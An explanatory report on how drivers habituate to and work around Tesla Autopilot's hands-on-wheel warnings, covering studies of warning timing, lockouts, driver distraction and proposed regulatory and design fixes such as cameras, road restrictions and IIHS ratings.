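The study by Mueller and colleagues is the most detailed record of how drivers respond to Tesla's warnings over time. The 14 participants, 12 of them men, were 25 to 58 years old, and none had used partial automation before. Each had half an hour of instruction in a parked 2020 Model 3 and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month.

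They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Over 1,233 trips the cars issued 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. The warnings had four phases:

| Phase | On the central screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly and a flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Drives on |
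| 3 | The same icon, with the light flashing faster | Two short tones | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red hands and a message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

Phase 1 could last about 15 seconds. Phase 2 usually lasted three seconds, and phases 3 and 4 together took about nine. The car sometimes went through the phases faster, and in three cases it went straight from the silent message to the lockout.

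Drivers ended 98% of reminders in phase 1. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those finished in a lockout. The pattern changed over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended in phase 1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average length of a phase 1 reminder | 3.45 s | 3.00 s | 3.00 s | 3.08 s |

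The drivers were therefore getting better at responding to reminders before they escalated, while also doing more of what triggers them. In the seconds around an ordinary reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Time spent on things unrelated to driving rose by nine points, and so did glances down or over the shoulder. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner than they had at first.

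Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found "windows of opportunity" in it. A driver at 70 mph who lets go of the wheel and picks up a phone might see the grey icon after half a minute. If the driver then waits 14 seconds and nudges the wheel, the sequence starts again. By then the car has travelled well over three-quarters of a mile without sounding an alert, and the driver has faced no penalty. A driver who lets the warning continue could lose Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which regular users in an earlier survey disliked far more than the reminders.

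Phase 1 reminders became about four-tenths of a second shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back on in both the first week and the last. They may have become more efficient at triggering the sensor once they responded. Drivers also ended 554 reminders by turning one of the small scroll wheels on the steering wheel.

The sensor may have contributed to some of the bad habits by triggering reminders when drivers were already holding the wheel. Drivers who keep getting such reminders may reasonably conclude that holding the wheel makes no difference. They already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1, compared with 43% in week 4. The study cannot test this explanation, since growing confidence in the car would produce the same change.

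It is hard to say whether the drivers were safer by the end. The figures in the table imply that they spent about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles under some kind of warning in week 1 and about 17 minutes in week 4. The total was similar, but less of it came in long stretches, and long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. However, the warnings responded only to the steering wheel, so a driver could have ended each one sooner while looking at a phone for longer.

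The study has other limits. The researchers coded behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so the rise in distraction may not apply to whole trips. All the participants were new to both the Tesla and Autopilot. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts largely reflects that driver's behaviour.

### Whether drivers can learn when the car will warn them

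Drivers can learn when to expect a warning only if its timing is consistent. In March 2020 Benjamin Bauchwitz and Mary Cummings, of Duke University, hired three 2018 Model 3s through a car-sharing service in North Carolina and tested them on a motorway and a closed track.

On the motorway, the driver set Autopilot to 70 mph, let go of the wheel, answered each reminder at once and let go again. In all three cars, the reminders came slightly over 30 seconds apart on average, rather than the 25 seconds in Tesla's specification. One came after 11 seconds, and in slower traffic some took more than 40. But the interval generally followed the car's speed quite closely, so a regular commuter could learn it without trying.

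Warnings that depended on the road were much less regular. In one test, the right-hand lane of the track ended at a row of cones, with a yellow line marking the shift and the old white markings still visible. In another, the lane markings disappeared before two sharp curves, and the driver ignored every alert. Each car made ten runs of each test.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane shift: runs with an alert | 6 | 3 | 7 |
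| Lane shift: runs in which the car avoided the cones | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Curves: first alert about 120 feet in | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Curves: first alert about 640 feet in | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Curves: first alert about 1,250 feet in | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The difference in the number of lane-shift alerts is small enough to be due to chance, but the differences on the curves are too large for that. At 35 mph, the first alert could come about two seconds into the bend or about 24. Bauchwitz and Cummings write that Tesla's specification called for an alert within 0.4 seconds of the markings disappearing. Once the alerts began, they nearly always escalated on schedule, reaching the second stage after ten seconds and the third after five more. In all 30 runs, the car eventually stopped safely by itself.

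Car 2 performed much worse than the other two. On the motorway it swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. It had received new software the evening before testing began, and it had a different computer and all-wheel drive. The other two cars ran the same software version on the track but different versions on the motorway. Three cars are too few to separate the effect of the software from that of other differences, so the tests do not show that identical Teslas behave differently.

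That limitation matters less to a driver trying to learn when the alert will come. Car 2 gave its first alert at 120 feet in five runs and at 1,250 feet in the other five, with the same software, track and speed. Brightness may have contributed, but the evidence was marginal, and no driver could use brightness to predict the alert anyway. Updates make the timing even harder to learn. The first stage lasted ten seconds in these tests and up to 15 in the cars Mueller and colleagues studied a year or two later.

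Drivers can therefore learn from practice how long they may take their hands off the wheel, but not when the car will warn them that it can no longer track the road, because sometimes it gives no warning.

### Better monitoring and stronger penalties

Driver-facing cameras are the most obvious improvement, and AAA's results favour them, but they do not guarantee attention. Cadillac's Super Cruise tracks the driver's eyes, yet many of its regular users told IIHS that they were comfortable not watching the road. NHTSA's test suggests that it also matters what the car does when the camera cannot monitor the driver. The car could prevent Autopilot from starting, or at least shorten the wait between reminders. Tesla's warnings with an obscured camera seem to have begun no earlier after the recall than before it.

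Changing the software does not reliably change behaviour either. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a parallel study in which three groups of drivers used different versions of Volvo's Pilot Assist. All three groups were more distracted with the system than without it, and one was distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on. Ian Reagan, who led the study, could not say whether the differences between the groups came from the software.

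The lockout probably deters some people. Lockouts became rarer each week in the Tesla study, and the driver who had 12 of them also grew quicker to respond. But three of the four drivers who got locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within about two seconds. They may have missed the message or not understood it. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first warning appeared. Some of these drivers may have been locked out because they misunderstood the sensor and thought they were already complying.

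Since the recall, Tesla can suspend a driver's access to Autopilot for a week after repeated offences. This should deter habitual offenders more than a lockout that ends with the trip, but Tesla has not published data on whether suspended drivers behave better once they regain access.

### Suitable roads and shared steering

Restricting Autopilot to motorways would work even on drivers who ignore every warning. It would have prevented the use of Autopilot at Williston and Delray Beach, as the NTSB argued, though not at Culver City or Mountain View. Carmakers already have the technology. Tesla was using map data to set Autosteer's speed limits in 2016, and Cadillac restricts Super Cruise to roads it has mapped. Because maps contain errors, Autopilot would occasionally be unavailable on a suitable motorway. This would annoy the driver, but it is a much smaller problem than Autopilot being available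 on a road with lorries crossing it.

Tesla would presumably object that drivers would lose a useful feature on other roads. That is a fair point about convenience, but it is an argument about safety only if Autosteer prevents crashes on those roads, and the published crash rates provide no evidence that it does.

Shared steering addresses the problem that an accidental nudge of the wheel switches off Autosteer but leaves cruise control on. With the rival systems that NHTSA tested, drivers can correct the car's position and don't have to remember to switch anything back on, which also encourages them to stay involved in steering.

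With Tesla's single-pull setting, the car starts to slow when Autopilot turns off, so the driver should realise that the mode has changed. This is simpler than redesigning the steering, but it helps only drivers who have found the setting. Five of the 20 crashes after the recall still involved an accidental override.

### Displays, training and names

In AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, William Horrey of the AAA Foundation recommends designing a system so that drivers know "exactly what mode the system is in" and why it behaves as it does. A larger message, like the one in Tesla's recall, helps only drivers who are looking at the screen.

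On-screen reminders to pay attention also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. During phase 1 reminders, the share of time that drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, and the share spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%. They looked away for only a second or so, but often when they were already holding the wheel. A sound or vibration would not require them to look anywhere, but designers tend to start with a silent message because it is less annoying and less likely to startle someone into braking or swerving.

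The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) reports that formal instruction improves drivers' knowledge of what a system does, but that most drivers neither look for it nor receive it and learn mainly by trial and error. Even if every buyer took a course, it might not keep them attentive. The 14 people in the Tesla study had an hour and a half of training, considerably more than Tesla's early customers got. Despite ample instruction about their role, within a month they were letting go of the wheel more and doing more things unrelated to driving. The training may still have prevented other mistakes, such as using Autopilot in the wrong place, but the study did not examine this.

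Plainer names are easy to adopt, and NHTSA noted that other makers prefer words such as "assist" or "team." But the surveys of regular users suggest that plainer names mainly help newcomers.

### Ratings and regulations

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards. According to Fortune (2024), the main timing rule is that the car should give both a visible and an audible alert within ten seconds if the driver's eyes are off the road or their hands are not ready to steer. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown. The Model 3s in the 2020 motorway tests waited about 30 seconds before doing anything.

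None of the 14 systems met every requirement for monitoring the driver, though Ford's came close. Lexus's Teammate and GM's Super Cruise met the requirements for warnings, and Tesla and Nissan nearly did. IIHS gave only Teammate an overall rating of acceptable and rated Tesla's systems poor. IIHS based the ratings on features that research suggests should work, and it would need several years of claims or police reports to find out whether cars with those features crash less. David Harkey, the institute's president, said manufacturers were already preparing changes in response.

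Unlike ratings, UN Regulation 171 can keep a car off the road in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. It took effect in September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", which roughly correspond to Level 2. A manufacturer seeking approval must show that the car monitors whether the driver is engaged, escalates its warnings and brings itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. The regulation also forbids marketing that would lead drivers to overestimate the system. One approval process therefore covers several matters that American authorities have handled separately, through a recall, a state advertising case and voluntary ratings.

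The United States has no equivalent rule. Mueller and colleagues point out that NHTSA's guidance on designing these systems for human drivers dates from 2016. American regulators usually act after a defect comes to light, as they did with Autopilot. By then, millions of cars may have the same design.

### The case against frequent reminders

One argument against strict monitoring is that drivers who get a warning every few minutes may stop using the system altogether instead of misusing it. They would then lose whatever benefit the automation would have brought. Many owners told Nordhoff and colleagues, for example, that Autopilot made driving less tiring.

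The month-long study offers some evidence against this. Ordinary reminders rose by 39% between the first and last weeks, but by only 26% per mile, which implies that people drove roughly 10% more on Autopilot by the end, despite a reminder every three miles. However, a month in a borrowed car is a short test, and an owner might lose patience after a year. Regular users in the earlier survey found reminders only mildly annoying. The owners interviewed in 2022 did describe abandoning Autopilot for weeks, but they did so because it braked suddenly for no reason.

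Disuse would also do less harm than the argument implies. An annoyed driver who gives up Autopilot keeps emergency braking and loses no clear safety benefit, so he or she is probably no worse off than before. A driver who defeats the sensor and keeps using Autopilot is certainly worse off.

Habituation is a more serious objection. A driver who receives hundreds of reminders a month may learn to nudge the wheel without looking up, so the nudge no longer shows whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla seems to have relaxed its reminders, since Claims Journal reports that many drivers say its systems now let them go for long periods without touching the wheel. Tesla still says that both Autopilot and FSD require hands on the wheel. Relaxing the reminders makes sense only if the camera reliably detects when the driver stops watching the road, and the videos of apparently sleeping drivers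 are a reason to doubt that it always does. A better sensor in the wheel would be less risky. In the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied, it could have removed about half of the reminders without relaxing any rule, because the drivers' hands were already on the wheel.
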